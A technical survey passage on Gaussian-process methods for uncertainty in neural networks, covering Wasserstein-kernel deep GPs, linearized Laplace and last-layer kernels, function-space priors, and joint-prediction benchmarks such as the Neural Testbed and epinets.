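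Popescu, Sharp and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Gaussian Processes with Wasserstein-2 Kernels*, worked out when high hidden-layer variance at an unfamiliar input leads to high output variance. To a first approximation, the second layer multiplies the variance it receives from the hidden layer by the squared slope of its own mean function. Suppose an unfamiliar input has a hidden variance of 1 and lands where the slope is 0.05, while a familiar one has a hidden variance of 0.01 and lands where the slope is 1. They contribute 0.0025 and 0.01 to the output variance, respectively. If the second layer's own variance is equal in both places, the model is more certain about the unfamiliar input.

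They also found that the part of the hidden layers' variance that reflects distance from the inducing points collapsed as the number of inducing points grew. Salimbeni and Deisenroth's linear mean functions prevented this. But when a layer reduced the number of dimensions, those mean functions kept only the directions in which the training data varied most, and the model had low variance in the discarded directions, like the one that separated the tennis ball from the lemon in the earlier fruit example.

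Their remedy is to let the kernel compare distributions as well as sampled values. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with means $m_1,m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1,s_2$, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance is

$$W_2^2=(m_1-m_2)^2+(s_1-s_2)^2$$

If a familiar input and an unfamiliar one both have a hidden mean of 0 but have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, the Wasserstein distance between them is 0.9. With a lengthscale of 1, the Wasserstein part of the kernel gives the pair a similarity of $\exp(-0.81)=0.44$, whereas a kernel on the means alone would give 1. The second layer's output can therefore depend on the first layer's uncertainty.

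*Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) applied the idea to convolutional GPs for medical images. Its model came close to U-Net, a standard convolutional network, at labelling tissue in brain scans. Popescu's *Distributional Deep Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports consistently better OOD detection on image tasks with this kind of kernel, and better performance on tabular data. The kernel preserves uncertainty from earlier layers, so it cannot flag an unfamiliar input if the first layer already assigns that input low uncertainty.

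### Comparison with deep ensembles

van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes*, compared a DSVI-trained deep GP with a deep ensemble and with a deep sigma point process (DSPP). Martin Jankowiak and colleagues introduced the DSPP in 2020. It has the same layers as a deep GP, but replaces the random draws between them with a few learned points and weights (eight in this comparison). Training directly maximizes the probability of the labels under the resulting mixture, with the usual penalties on the layers. The method therefore aims at good predictive distributions and not at an accurate posterior over functions.

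The first dataset, CASP, has 45,730 protein structures and a numerical target between 0 and 21. The second has 11,500 one-second brain recordings, and the task is to detect epileptic seizures. For regression, ECE is the average gap between the stated and actual coverage of prediction intervals.

| Model | CASP mean absolute error | CASP NLL | CASP ECE | Seizure accuracy | Seizure NLL | Seizure ECE |
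|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep GP | 3.425 | 3.412 | 0.132 | 91.2% | 0.258 | 0.054 |
| DSPP | 4.016 | 2.985 | 0.026 | 96.9% | 0.091 | 0.035 |
| Deep ensemble | 5.525 | 3.387 | 0.112 | 97.6% | 0.073 | 0.040 |

The deep GP had the worst calibration and NLL on both datasets, and its intervals on CASP were consistently too narrow. The DSPP had the best calibration on both. Since it shares the deep GP's structure, its advantage must come mostly from its different objective and learned points.

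van der Lende and colleagues then corrupted the test inputs in five ways, including noise, missing values and outliers, at increasing severity. Their abstract concludes that ensembles are more robust, but the detailed results are more mixed. On CASP, the ensemble's ECE stayed near 0.11 throughout, while the DSPP's rose but remained lower at most severities. On the seizure data, the DSPP had the lowest median ECE at most levels, but its accuracy fell faster than the ensemble's and its calibration varied more under strong corruption.

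The ensemble's stability on CASP is also weak evidence of robustness. Its error was 61% higher than the deep GP's even on clean data, which suggests poor training, and if a model makes little use of its inputs, its predictions will change little when those inputs are corrupted. The deep GP's rising ECE is a more serious concern, because its uncertainty was supposed to grow as inputs moved away from the training data. Both datasets are small and tabular, so the results don't directly show how the methods would compare on images or text.

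### Emulating computer models

Deep GPs have found a more natural use as emulators, which are fast statistical substitutes for slow computer simulations. Scientists run the simulator at a limited number of settings, fit a GP to the results and use it to predict the results at other settings. *Generalized and Scalable Deep Gaussian Process Emulation* (Ming and Williamson, 2026) lists optimization, sensitivity analysis and calibration against real measurements as the main applications. The uncertainty in the predictions is directly useful, for example in choosing which setting to simulate next.

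Deep GPs also suit simulators because a simulator's inputs are usually a few physical quantities, so distances between them are meaningful without a network to extract features. The output may also change smoothly over most settings but abruptly near a threshold, which suits a deep GP better than a single GP.

Many simulators are deterministic, however, and noise-free data are exactly where DSVI's inner layers collapse. One alternative is fully Bayesian inference, which samples the hidden values and kernel settings together. It accounts for more of the uncertainty than DSVI but generally takes longer. Stochastic imputation, which Deyu Ming and colleagues developed in 2023, is a compromise. It treats the hidden values as missing data and alternates between two steps:

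1. Draw plausible hidden values given the data and the current kernel settings.
2. Fit each GP's settings by maximum likelihood, as if those hidden values were observations.

Once the hidden values are filled in, every GP in the stack has known inputs and outputs. Closed-form formulas then pass a mean and variance through the layers to make a new prediction, and the method averages these predictions over several imputations. Different imputations can contain different inner functions, each with a matching outer function, so the posterior keeps the dependence between them that DSVI discards. Unlike fully Bayesian inference, the method uses a single estimate of each kernel setting.

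Imputation uses the hidden values at every simulated setting, so without further approximation its kernel matrices grow with the number of runs. Ming and Williamson reduce the computation with the Vecchia approximation, which makes each value depend directly on only a few neighbours. They also add a final layer for simulators with random outputs, such as counts or categories. For example, one deep GP output can set an agent-based model's average result at each input, and another can set the spread between repeated runs.

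## Giving an ordinary network a Gaussian process prior or posterior

SNGP and deep GPs both require a special model from the start of training, but many developers already have a trained network and want to keep it. Post-hoc methods keep the network's predictions unchanged and build a GP around them. Other methods choose a GP prior first, then train an ordinary network to be consistent with it.

### From trained weights to a Gaussian process

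Let $\hat w$ be the trained weights, and let $J(x)$ be the row of derivatives of the network's output with respect to each weight. For weights close to $\hat w$,

$$f(x,w) \approx f(x,\hat w) + J(x)(w-\hat w)$$

The right-hand side is linear in $w$, though not in $x$. As with any fixed features, giving every component of $w-\hat w$ an independent Gaussian prior with variance $1/\lambda$ makes the linearized network a GP, here with mean $f(x,\hat w)$ and kernel

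$$k(x,x') = \frac{1}{\lambda}J(x)J(x')^\top$$

The usual GP formula then gives the posterior variance, and the trained network's prediction is the mean. This is the linearized Laplace approximation. *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes* (2019) generalized the connection by expressing Gaussian approximations to a network's posterior as GP regression.

With all the weights included, $J(x)J(x')^\top$ is the neural tangent kernel of the trained network. If only the last layer's weights $v$ can vary, the output is $\phi(x)^\top v$ and its derivative with respect to $v$ is $\phi(x)$. The kernel is then the inner product of learned features, $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$, so the model is DKL with a linear kernel and a frozen network (the neural linear model). The tangent kernel is this last-layer kernel plus a contribution from the earlier weights:

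$$J(x)J(x')^\top = \phi(x)^\top\phi(x') + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{earlier}}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_j}\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w_j}$$

The extra sum may change only the scale of the uncertainty. In the two-layer linear network $f(x)=bax$ with $a=b=1$, the last-layer kernel is $xx'$ and the tangent kernel is $2xx'$, so doubling the last-layer kernel's prior variance makes them identical. In $f(x)=b\tanh(ax)$ with the same weights, the sum also changes the shape of the uncertainty. After one noise-free observation at $x=1$, the last-layer kernel leaves no variance anywhere, because it has only one feature. The tangent kernel leaves a variance of 0.21 at $x=3$, because changing $a$ bends the curve, while changing $b$ only rescales it.

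Both kernels behave differently from the squared exponential far from the data. With an inner-product kernel, the prior variance at an input is the squared length of its feature vector, and the posterior variance can't exceed the prior variance. An unfamiliar photograph that activates few features therefore gets a low variance, even if the training data provide little information about it.

The tangent kernel also takes far more computation. According to *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, the computation for exact inference grows with the cube of the product of the number of observations and the number of outputs. For ImageNet, that product is 1.28 billion. Working with weights instead doesn't help much, because a covariance matrix for the 124 million weights of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, would take about 60 petabytes to store.

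### Comparing the two kernels in theory

In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Joseph Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) asked whether the extra computation for the earlier layers is worthwhile. Their theoretical comparison uses the free energy (the negative log marginal likelihood), so lower is better. They used random matrix theory to find its limit as the number of training points $n$ and the layer widths grow together in fixed ratios.

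The lowest possible free energy is $(1+\log 2\pi)/2\approx1.42$ per training point. For noise variances below 1 and a suitable $\lambda$, both kernels reach it when the network is much wider than $n$. When $n$ is much larger than the width, only the tangent kernel can reach it, and the last-layer kernel's free energy grows without limit as the noise shrinks. In practice, $n$ is usually much larger than the width. For example, ImageNet has about 625 training images for each of ResNet-50's 2,048 last-layer features.

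The theorem concerns randomly initialized networks and assumes that the targets are independent Gaussian noise, unrelated to the inputs. No kernel can learn anything from such targets. The best one treats all the training inputs as unrelated, which 2,048 features cannot do for a million images. The theorem therefore does not test whether a kernel has learned a useful similarity, which is the reason for using a trained network.

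Joseph Wilson and colleagues argue that the last-layer kernel's disadvantage disappears with training. On synthetic data, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and several UCI datasets, its free energy started higher than the tangent kernel's but ended lower. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they use the trained network as the GP's mean. Once the network fits its training data, the fit term approaches zero and the comparison depends on the determinant. The tangent kernel matrix is the last-layer matrix plus a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so its determinant can't be smaller. At equal settings, the last-layer kernel will therefore have the lower free energy whether or not its variances are better.

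The paper also cites a result that the kernels' eigenvalues stay close to their initial values when two-layer networks are trained with small enough steps. That result does not cover stochastic gradient descent or Adam, and the paper leaves the extension to realistic trained networks to future work. The experiments are the stronger part of the paper.

### Sampling without a covariance matrix

To compare the kernels on large models, Joseph Wilson and colleagues needed a way to draw functions from either posterior without building a kernel matrix. Their program, LinearSampling, works as follows:

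1. Linearize the trained network in the chosen weights, either all of them or only the last layer.
2. Draw starting weights from a Gaussian centred on the trained values.
3. Train the linearized model by gradient descent on squared error. The targets are the training outputs in regression and the original network's own logits in classification.
4. Repeat from new starting weights (ten times in most of the image experiments), and use the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty.

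Gradient descent changes only the combinations of weights that affect the training outputs, and the rest keep their random starting values. Copies of the network trained from different random starting weights agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere. In the limit of zero noise, the copies are provably exact samples from the GP posterior, provided some combinations of weights have no effect on the training outputs.

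The last layer usually violates this condition, since a million noise-free images can determine all 2,048 weights and leave no variance. In practice, many directions in feature space are almost unused, and gradient descent barely moves the weights along them. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the random component shrinks to 0.003% of its starting size in a direction with squared singular value 1, but stays at 99.9% in a direction with squared singular value 0.0001. Stopping early therefore preserves some variance. Joseph Wilson and colleagues suggest that treating these weak directions as unused may improve the uncertainty estimates. But the reported last-layer variance then depends partly on the stopping time, which is not a setting of the GP.

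### From UCI datasets to GPT-2

On nine UCI regression datasets, the last-layer version had the better NLL on seven, but most of the differences were within the variation between runs. The clear exception was Song, the dataset with the largest network, where the last-layer version scored 0.397 and the all-weights version 0.646. Tuning the scale of the variance separately for each version on held-out data removed any difference due only to scale.

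The image experiments measure how well uncertainty separates correct predictions from errors and from predictions on unfamiliar images. The table gives AUROCs for ResNet-50. "Variance" is the variance of the top class's probability across samples, and "MI" is mutual information, another measure of how much the samples disagree. The unfamiliar images are CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 model, CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-100 model, and photographs of plants for the ImageNet model.

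| Training data | Method | Errors (variance) | Unfamiliar (variance) | Unfamiliar (MI) | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All weights | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.907 | 7.6 min | 22.0 GB |
| CIFAR-10 | Last layer | 0.922 | 0.896 | 0.900 | 34 s | 10.5 GB |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of ten | 0.920 | 0.909 | 0.919 | 47.8 h | 14.2 GB |
| CIFAR-100 | All weights | 0.770 | 0.792 | 0.887 | 7.4 min | 22.2 GB |
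| CIFAR-100 | Last layer | 0.826 | 0.838 | 0.878 | 33 s | 10.8 GB |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble of ten | 0.783 | 0.797 | 0.891 | 46.9 h | 14.4 GB |
| ImageNet | All weights | 0.813 | 0.796 | 0.895 | 22.0 h | 66.1 GB |
| ImageNet | Last layer | 0.811 | 0.773 | 0.918 | 10.7 h | 14.8 GB |

The times for the linearized versions exclude training the original network. An ensemble would have taken too much computation on ImageNet, so the only other baseline there is Monte Carlo dropout, whose variance detected errors no better than chance (0.500).

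The paper also reports the log-probability of the correct class after tuning the variance scale. On ImageNet, this was −0.961 for all weights and −0.963 for the last layer. This agreement means little because every method in the comparison uses the original network's prediction as its mean. Even dropout, whose variance was useless for ranking, scored −0.965.

On the image tasks, the last-layer version was slightly better on average at detecting errors. But when scored by mutual information, the version with all the weights was better at detecting unfamiliar images on seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset, by up to 5.5%, with the exception on ImageNet. These gains are small for the extra computation, but their direction is what one would expect if earlier layers hold some information about what is unfamiliar.

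For language, they fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative and measured how well the variance detected errors.

| Method | AUROC for errors | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.842 ± 0.015 | 2.55 h | 71 GB |
| Last layer | 0.823 ± 0.025 | 0.26 h | 21 GB |

The difference is within the variation across five runs, and the last layer took a tenth of the time. The test covers only two classes and familiar reviews, so it provides no evidence about unfamiliar text or next-token prediction.

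Joseph Wilson and colleagues infer that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features and not from the features themselves, but the experiments support a narrower conclusion. Both versions cover only small changes around one trained network, so they leave out the quite different features that the network might have learned in another training run. An ensemble includes such features, and it detected unfamiliar images better than either version on CIFAR-10.

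### The case for the earlier layers

Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, take the opposite view, that last-layer methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty because they ignore the earlier weights. They approximate the derivatives with respect to those weights as a linear function of the last-layer features, $A\phi(x)$, and fit $A$ by least squares on the training data. The approximate tangent kernel is then

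$$\phi(x)^\top(I+A^\top A)\,\phi(x')$$

Once $A$ is available, inference takes about as much computation as for a standard last layer, and using a random subset of the training data reduces it. The posterior variance is provably never smaller than a standard last layer's.

The formula shows that this is still a last-layer model, with prior covariance $I+A^\top A$ on the weights instead of $I$. Two inputs with the same last-layer features still get the same variance, so the method can't undo feature collapse. The theorem compares the two models at the same prior scale, but raising the standard model's prior variance would also increase its posterior variance.

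Their experiments include a useful control, the variational last layer, which James Harrison and colleagues introduced in 2024. It also confines uncertainty to the output weights but learns the distribution of those weights during training. In the bandit task, a program repeatedly chooses among actions and needs good uncertainty estimates to find a rare high reward. Regret is the reward the program loses, as a percentage of what random choices would lose.

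| Test | Standard last layer | Variational last layer | Corrected last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, NLL | 3.39 | 3.19 | 3.10 |
| Energy, NLL | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Telling white wine from red, AUROC | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Hardest bandit task, regret | 55.8 | 24.4 | 21.8 |

The correction clearly improves on the standard last layer, but the variational last layer gets most of the same gain without using the earlier layers' derivatives. Much of the standard method's weakness therefore seems to come from how it sets the last layer's distribution.

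On CIFAR-10, the correction lowered ECE from 0.046 to 0.029 and raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.88 to 0.91. The underlying network was weak, with an NLL near 0.57, compared with 0.211 for the SGD-trained network in Milsom and colleagues' experiments. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because a badly scaled last layer loses information but a well-tuned one loses little on most of these tests.

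### Fitting only the variance

Variational linearized Laplace, which Luis Ortega and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the tangent kernel but summarizes the data with inducing points. Training can then use small batches, as with any SVGP, and the mean stays equal to the network's prediction. The method still requires derivatives with respect to every weight.

*Fixed-Mean Gaussian Processes for Post-hoc Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ortega, Rodriguez-Santana and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) removed the derivatives too. In an SVGP, the variance does not depend on the mean of the inducing values, so one can choose the two separately. With a universal kernel, such as the squared exponential, sums of kernel functions can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The GP's mean can therefore match the trained network, and training only has to fit the inducing points,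 their covariance and the kernel settings.

Fitting these models with the ELBO can drive the variance to zero. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$, a predictive variance $v$ lowers the expected log-probability of an observation by $v/(2\sigma_n^2)$, and the fixed mean cannot compensate. Ortega and colleagues therefore use α-divergences, a family of objectives that includes averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm. For example, if the network's error is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1, raising $v$ from 0 to 0.9 worsens the average log-probability from −4.8 to −9.3 but improves the logarithm of the average probability from −4.8 to −1.4. Maximizing the latter therefore fits the variance to the error.

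The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works even when the weights are unavailable. Ortega and colleagues applied it to ResNets on ImageNet and to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, without access to CLIP's weights or training data. They report better uncertainty estimates and less computation than other post-hoc methods. But in their one-dimensional example, the fitted variance also follows noise that changes with the input. The variance measures the size of likely errors, so it is not purely epistemic, and more data would not necessarily reduce it.

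### Gaussian processes on several hidden layers

To get around feature collapse, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks*, also use the earlier hidden layers, where it is less common. Their deep Vecchia ensemble passes the training inputs through a frozen network and stores the output of each hidden layer. It fits a separate GP from each layer's features to the targets, using the Vecchia approximation with neighbours chosen by distance in that layer. It then combines the predictions with weights $\beta_k$ that sum to 1:

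$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_k\frac{\beta_k}{\sigma_k^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2\sum_k\frac{\beta_k\mu_k}{\sigma_k^2}$$

The method needs no spectral normalization or retraining, and the neighbours show which training examples each layer represents as similar. But its success depends heavily on the weights given to the layers. In the fruit example, a layer that kept roughness would give the tennis ball a variance of 1, while a collapsed layer would give it 0.087. With equal weights, the combined variance is only 0.16, because the layer with the lower variance has more influence in the formula. Reducing the collapsed layer's weight to 0.1 raises the variance to 0.49. The method also works only for regression.

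In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) replace the activation functions of a frozen network with GPs whose means equal the original activations, then pass the variances forward to the output. The network's predictions don't change, and the method needs only one forward pass, without sampling. They report that on tasks up to language modelling, its calibration and OOD detection matched or beat those of strong post-hoc baselines.

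### Training towards a chosen prior

All these methods keep the function that ordinary training produced. One can instead start from beliefs about the function, such as how smooth or periodic it is. Such beliefs are hard to express as a prior on weights, because a single weight has no interpretable meaning. Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024) add in *FSP-Laplace* that the usual independent Gaussian prior on weights behaves pathologically in deep networks.

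In 2019, Shengyang Sun and colleagues proposed functional variational Bayesian neural networks. The weights are random, so the network defines a distribution over functions $q(f)$, and training maximizes an ELBO with a GP prior $p(f)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid f)] - \text{KL}[q(f)\,\|\,p(f)]$$

They estimated the penalty from the network's outputs at a finite set of inputs. Molina, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues object that this defines only the prior over functions, while the approximate posterior is still a distribution over weights.

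More seriously, the penalty is usually infinite. In 2020, David Burt and colleagues analysed when this happens, and a random straight line shows why. Let $q$ be $f(x)=w_0+w_1x$ with standard Gaussian weights, and let the prior be a squared-exponential GP with unit lengthscale and variance. The divergence is 0 at the single input 0 and 0.18 at the inputs 0 and 1. At any three inputs it is infinite, because the line's values are always collinear, and collinear values have probability zero under the GP. A network with a million weights has the same problem at a million and one inputs. With fewer inputs the estimate can be finite, but it depends on their number and location.

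Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- Tim Rudner and colleagues (2022) linearize the network, so that Gaussian weights give a GP, and compare the two distributions at a finite set of context points, where the divergence has a closed form. In a version for continual learning, Zhuo, Hao and Kuruoğlu (2025), in *Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference via Gaussian Mixture Approximation*, explain the price. The method assumes that the two distributions agree everywhere else once the values at those points are known. To save computation, it also ignores the covariances between points, which joint predictions need.
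- Veit Wild and colleagues (2022) replace the divergence with other measures of discrepancy between Gaussian distributions over functions, such as the Wasserstein distance, which stays finite.
- A regularized divergence adds a little noise to both distributions before comparing them. In the straight-line example this makes the penalty at the inputs 0, 1 and 2 finite, but reducing the noise variance from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds about 2.3 to it, so the amount of noise becomes another setting to choose.

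FSP-Laplace avoids the divergence altogether. It trains a single network with the penalty

$$\tfrac12\,(f(C)-\mu(C))^\top K(C,C)^{-1}(f(C)-\mu(C))$$

where $C$ is a set of context points, and $\mu$ and $K$ are the prior's mean and kernel. With a zero-mean squared-exponential prior and context points at 0 and 1, outputs of 1 and 0.5 incur a penalty of 0.51, while outputs of 1 and −1 incur 2.54. After training, the method linearizes the network and applies a Laplace approximation, with a prior on the weights derived from the GP.

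This lets the chosen prior influence both the fit and the error bars, but not fully determine them. The penalty has little effect far from every context point. The linearized network can also produce only combinations of its own tangent features, and Cinquin and colleagues acknowledge that their method drops the prior's probability in all other directions. The variance may therefore not return to the prior variance away from the data.

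The method is competitive on standard regression and classification, and it improves results most where scientists know something about the function in advance. *laplax* (2025), a software library for Laplace approximations, offers it for scientific problems of this kind. For images, Cinquin and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what makes a good prior over functions.

These methods have also been tested only at a much smaller scale than the post-hoc ones. Sun and colleagues used mostly small fully connected networks, Rudner and colleagues used networks as large as ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the image tests of FSP-Laplace used small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

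### Priors that one can only sample

A prior over functions can also be an implicit process, meaning one from which a program can draw functions without being able to compute their probability. Examples include a network with random weights and a scientific simulator. Variational implicit processes, which Chao Ma and colleagues introduced in 2019, draw a fixed set of functions from the prior and learn a Gaussian distribution over the coefficients used to add them together. With 100 functions, this is again a model with 100 features. A 2026 extension makes the distribution over the coefficients more flexible but still uses a fixed set of functions.

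Ortega, Masegosa and Nielsen (2026), in *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes*, instead draw a new prior function $g$ for every posterior sample and correct it:

$$f(x) = g(x) + K(x,Z)K(Z,Z)^{-1}\,[\mathbf{u}-g(Z)]$$

Here $Z$ holds the inducing inputs, $\mathbf{u}$ is a draw of the posterior values there, and $K$ is the prior covariance. For example, with one inducing input at 0.5 and a squared-exponential covariance, if $g(0.5)=-0.4$ and the posterior draw is 0.8, the correction is 1.2 at the inducing input, 0.39 at $x=2$ and 0.003 at $x=4$. Far from the data, the sample is a draw from the prior, a behaviour that a finite set of features loses.

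The penalty is also finite, because the prior and posterior differ only in the distribution of $\mathbf{u}$. For a GP prior, the method reduces to the ordinary SVGP. For other priors, it matches the original prior's mean and covariance but not necessarily its finer structure.

The covariance generally has to be estimated from a finite number of prior draws, and its errors resemble the ripples of random Fourier features. With 100 draws, the estimated correlation between two unrelated function values is typically about 0.1 or −0.1, so the correction can be nonzero in regions where it should be zero. Ortega, Masegosa and Nielsen describe the results on regression, classification and forecasting as broadly competitive with existing methods.

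## How uncertainty over functions is tested

Most of the scores in the earlier sections evaluate one prediction at a time, so they cannot show whether a model has a good distribution over functions. For example, a fair coin and a coin that is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed both have a 0.5 probability of heads on a single toss. But the probability of ten heads in a row is 1/1024 for the fair coin and 1/2 for the other.

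Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) use a similar pair of coins in *The Neural Testbed* to show why this matters for decisions. Suppose a player wants as many heads as possible in 100 tosses and can choose either coin each time. Always tossing the fair coin gives 50 heads on average. Starting with the other coin, and switching to the fair one if the first toss is tails, gives about 75. The single-toss probabilities alone give no reason to try the other coin. A GP's posterior covariance contains the missing information.

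### Doing well on the usual scores without a posterior

| Score | What it measures | What can do well without a posterior over functions |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | Whether confidence matches accuracy on average | An ordinary network after temperature scaling |
| NLL | The probability of each correct label, one at a time | An accurate network with well-scaled confidence |
| OOD AUROC | Whether unfamiliar inputs rank as more uncertain than familiar ones | A density model fitted to the features |
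| Selective prediction | Whether accuracy rises as the model abstains on its most uncertain inputs | Ordinary softmax confidence |

Temperature scaling can lower ECE without adding a posterior. If a two-class network is 95% confident in every prediction but right only 80% of the time, dividing all its logits by 2.12 reduces every confidence to 80% and the ECE from 0.15 to zero.

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, test selective prediction by varying the share of inputs on which the model abstains and averaging its accuracy on the rest. They rank inputs by total uncertainty, so the test does not require a model to distinguish an ambiguous image from an unfamiliar one. An ordinary network is highly competitive on this test.

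OOD detection does not require a posterior either. DDU and DUQ have none, yet Gillis and Trappenberg rate both among the best detectors.

### Is OOD detection a test of epistemic uncertainty?

The main argument for testing on unfamiliar inputs, from Hofman and colleagues, is that an input from a distribution the model has never seen is the prototypical case of ignorance. The test is also easy to run because it needs no labels for these inputs. For a GP with a squared-exponential kernel, it checks whether the variance rises away from the data, as the prior implies. A poor result can therefore expose feature collapse or a bad approximation.

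AUROC depends only on how inputs are ranked, so multiplying every variance by 1,000 would leave it unchanged. It also doesn't measure correlations between errors, or the model's ignorance about inputs that look familiar, such as members of a rare class.

A correct posterior can fail an OOD detection test. If the true function is known to be a straight line, two noise-free observations leave no epistemic variance anywhere. Familiar and distant inputs then have the same variance, so the AUROC is 0.5. This supports Bickford Smith and colleagues' objection to equating epistemic uncertainty with distance. OOD detection is useful in its own right, but a high AUROC is weak evidence of a good posterior.

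### Scoring several predictions at once

A joint prediction assigns a probability to every combination of labels for a batch of inputs $x_1,\dots,x_\tau$. If $q(f)$ is the model's posterior over functions, the probability of the observed labels is

$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau) = \int \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} p(y_t \mid f(x_t))\,dq(f)$$

To estimate the joint probability of $\tau$ labels, one draws a function, multiplies the probabilities it gives to the labels, and averages these products over many draws. The logarithm of this average is the joint log-likelihood, and its negative is the joint loss, which equals the ordinary NLL when $\tau=1$. A single network represents only one function, so its joint prediction is the product of its separate predictions.

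For ten tosses of the two-headed or two-tailed coin, a correct model has a joint loss of $\log 2 = 0.69$, and a model that treats the tosses as independent has a loss of 6.93. The correct model has a lower loss because it learns from earlier tosses in the batch. The joint log-likelihood is the sum of each label's log-probability given the labels before it, and after the first toss the correct model is certain of the rest. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) interprets the joint score as a measure of how quickly a model can learn from new data.

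*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves two results connecting these scores to decisions. For some decision problems, a model with perfect separate predictions chooses no better than at random. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, choosing by the joint prediction loses at most $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$ in expected reward, where KL is the divergence from the ideal joint prediction to the model's. A divergence of 0.02, for example, limits the loss to 0.2. The bound is loose but holds for every such reward function.

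### Which methods separate

*The Neural Testbed* generates two-class problems from random neural networks with two inputs, so the true class probabilities are known. The training sets range from 1 to 1,000 points. In the next table, both losses are divergences from the true probabilities, and the joint loss uses batches of ten inputs. Prior functions are fixed random networks added to the members of an ensemble to make them disagree where data are scarce. A hypermodel generates a network's weights from a random input.

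| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Loss, one input | Joint loss, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.3% | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational weights | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
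| Langevin sampling of weights | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods differ little on the first three scores, but Langevin sampling has a joint loss 31% lower than the single network's. An ordinary deep ensemble barely improves on the single network. The ensemble with prior functions has the worst ECE but the second-best joint loss.

That ensemble's prior functions came from the same random process as the data, an advantage it would not have on real problems. Osband and colleagues partly addressed this by changing the activation function and width of the generating network, and the joint results stayed largely the same.

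GP hybrids did badly on this benchmark. Osband and colleagues tried a GP whose kernel is the inner product of a trained network's features, but left it out of the main comparison because it did worse than the other methods. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) found that linearized Laplace approximations, including a last-layer version, were much worse than simple baselines. These models have a finite number of features, so the results may not apply to a squared-exponential kernel on learned features.

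### Choosing the batches

When there are many possible inputs, random batches are a poor test of whether a model captures dependence between outcomes. Suppose there are 1,000 coins, each with an unknown bias. A batch of ten random tosses uses the same coin twice only about 4% of the time, so a model that ignores all dependence scores almost perfectly. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem in logistic regression. With five or more input dimensions, even batches of 10,000 inputs did not produce a twofold difference in loss between the optimal model and one that always predicted 50%.

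Their remedy is dyadic sampling, which picks two inputs at random and fills a batch of ten by drawing repeatedly from those two. With only one input, a model that gave all inputs the same unknown probability would score perfectly. For a GP, pairs are enough in principle, because the means and pairwise covariances determine the whole distribution.

Osband and colleagues then compared the seven methods in the table on ten real datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. After tuning, no method significantly beat a single network on separate predictions. Their losses on joint predictions differed widely, and these losses had a correlation of 0.94 with the joint losses on the synthetic problems. The comparison used small fully connected networks and did not include a GP hybrid.

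Dyadic sampling is biased on real images, because each image usually has only one recorded label, which the batch repeats. Suppose two models both give the correct class a probability of 0.6 for each of the two images. In the first model, every sampled function gives 0.6, and the joint loss is 5.1. In the second, 60% of the functions give the correct class a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0, independently for the two images. The second model's loss is 1.0, even if the images are so ambiguous that people would disagree about their labels. The score therefore favours models that represent all uncertainty as epistemic. Osband and colleagues tried cropping and flipping the repeated images on ImageNet and got similar results, but this doesn't remove the bias, because the copies keep the same label.

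### Joint predictions on ImageNet

In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues measured SNGP's joint loss at this scale. SNGP's usual scaling formula treats each input separately, so joint prediction requires sampling from the output layer. They added a temperature for the sampled logits and tuned SNGP for joint loss. The temperature improved joint loss considerably without harming predictions for individual inputs, but SNGP still did not match an ensemble of ten ResNet-50s. SNGP also appeared to be less accurate than the other methods.

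The epinet is a small network that takes a trained network's features and a random vector, and adds its output to that network's logits. Different random vectors give different functions. On ImageNet, the combined model had a lower joint loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters in total than two of them. *Experts Don't Cheat* cautions that the theory behind the epinet's training assumes data from a distribution of a known form, and that the method may not be calibrated otherwise.

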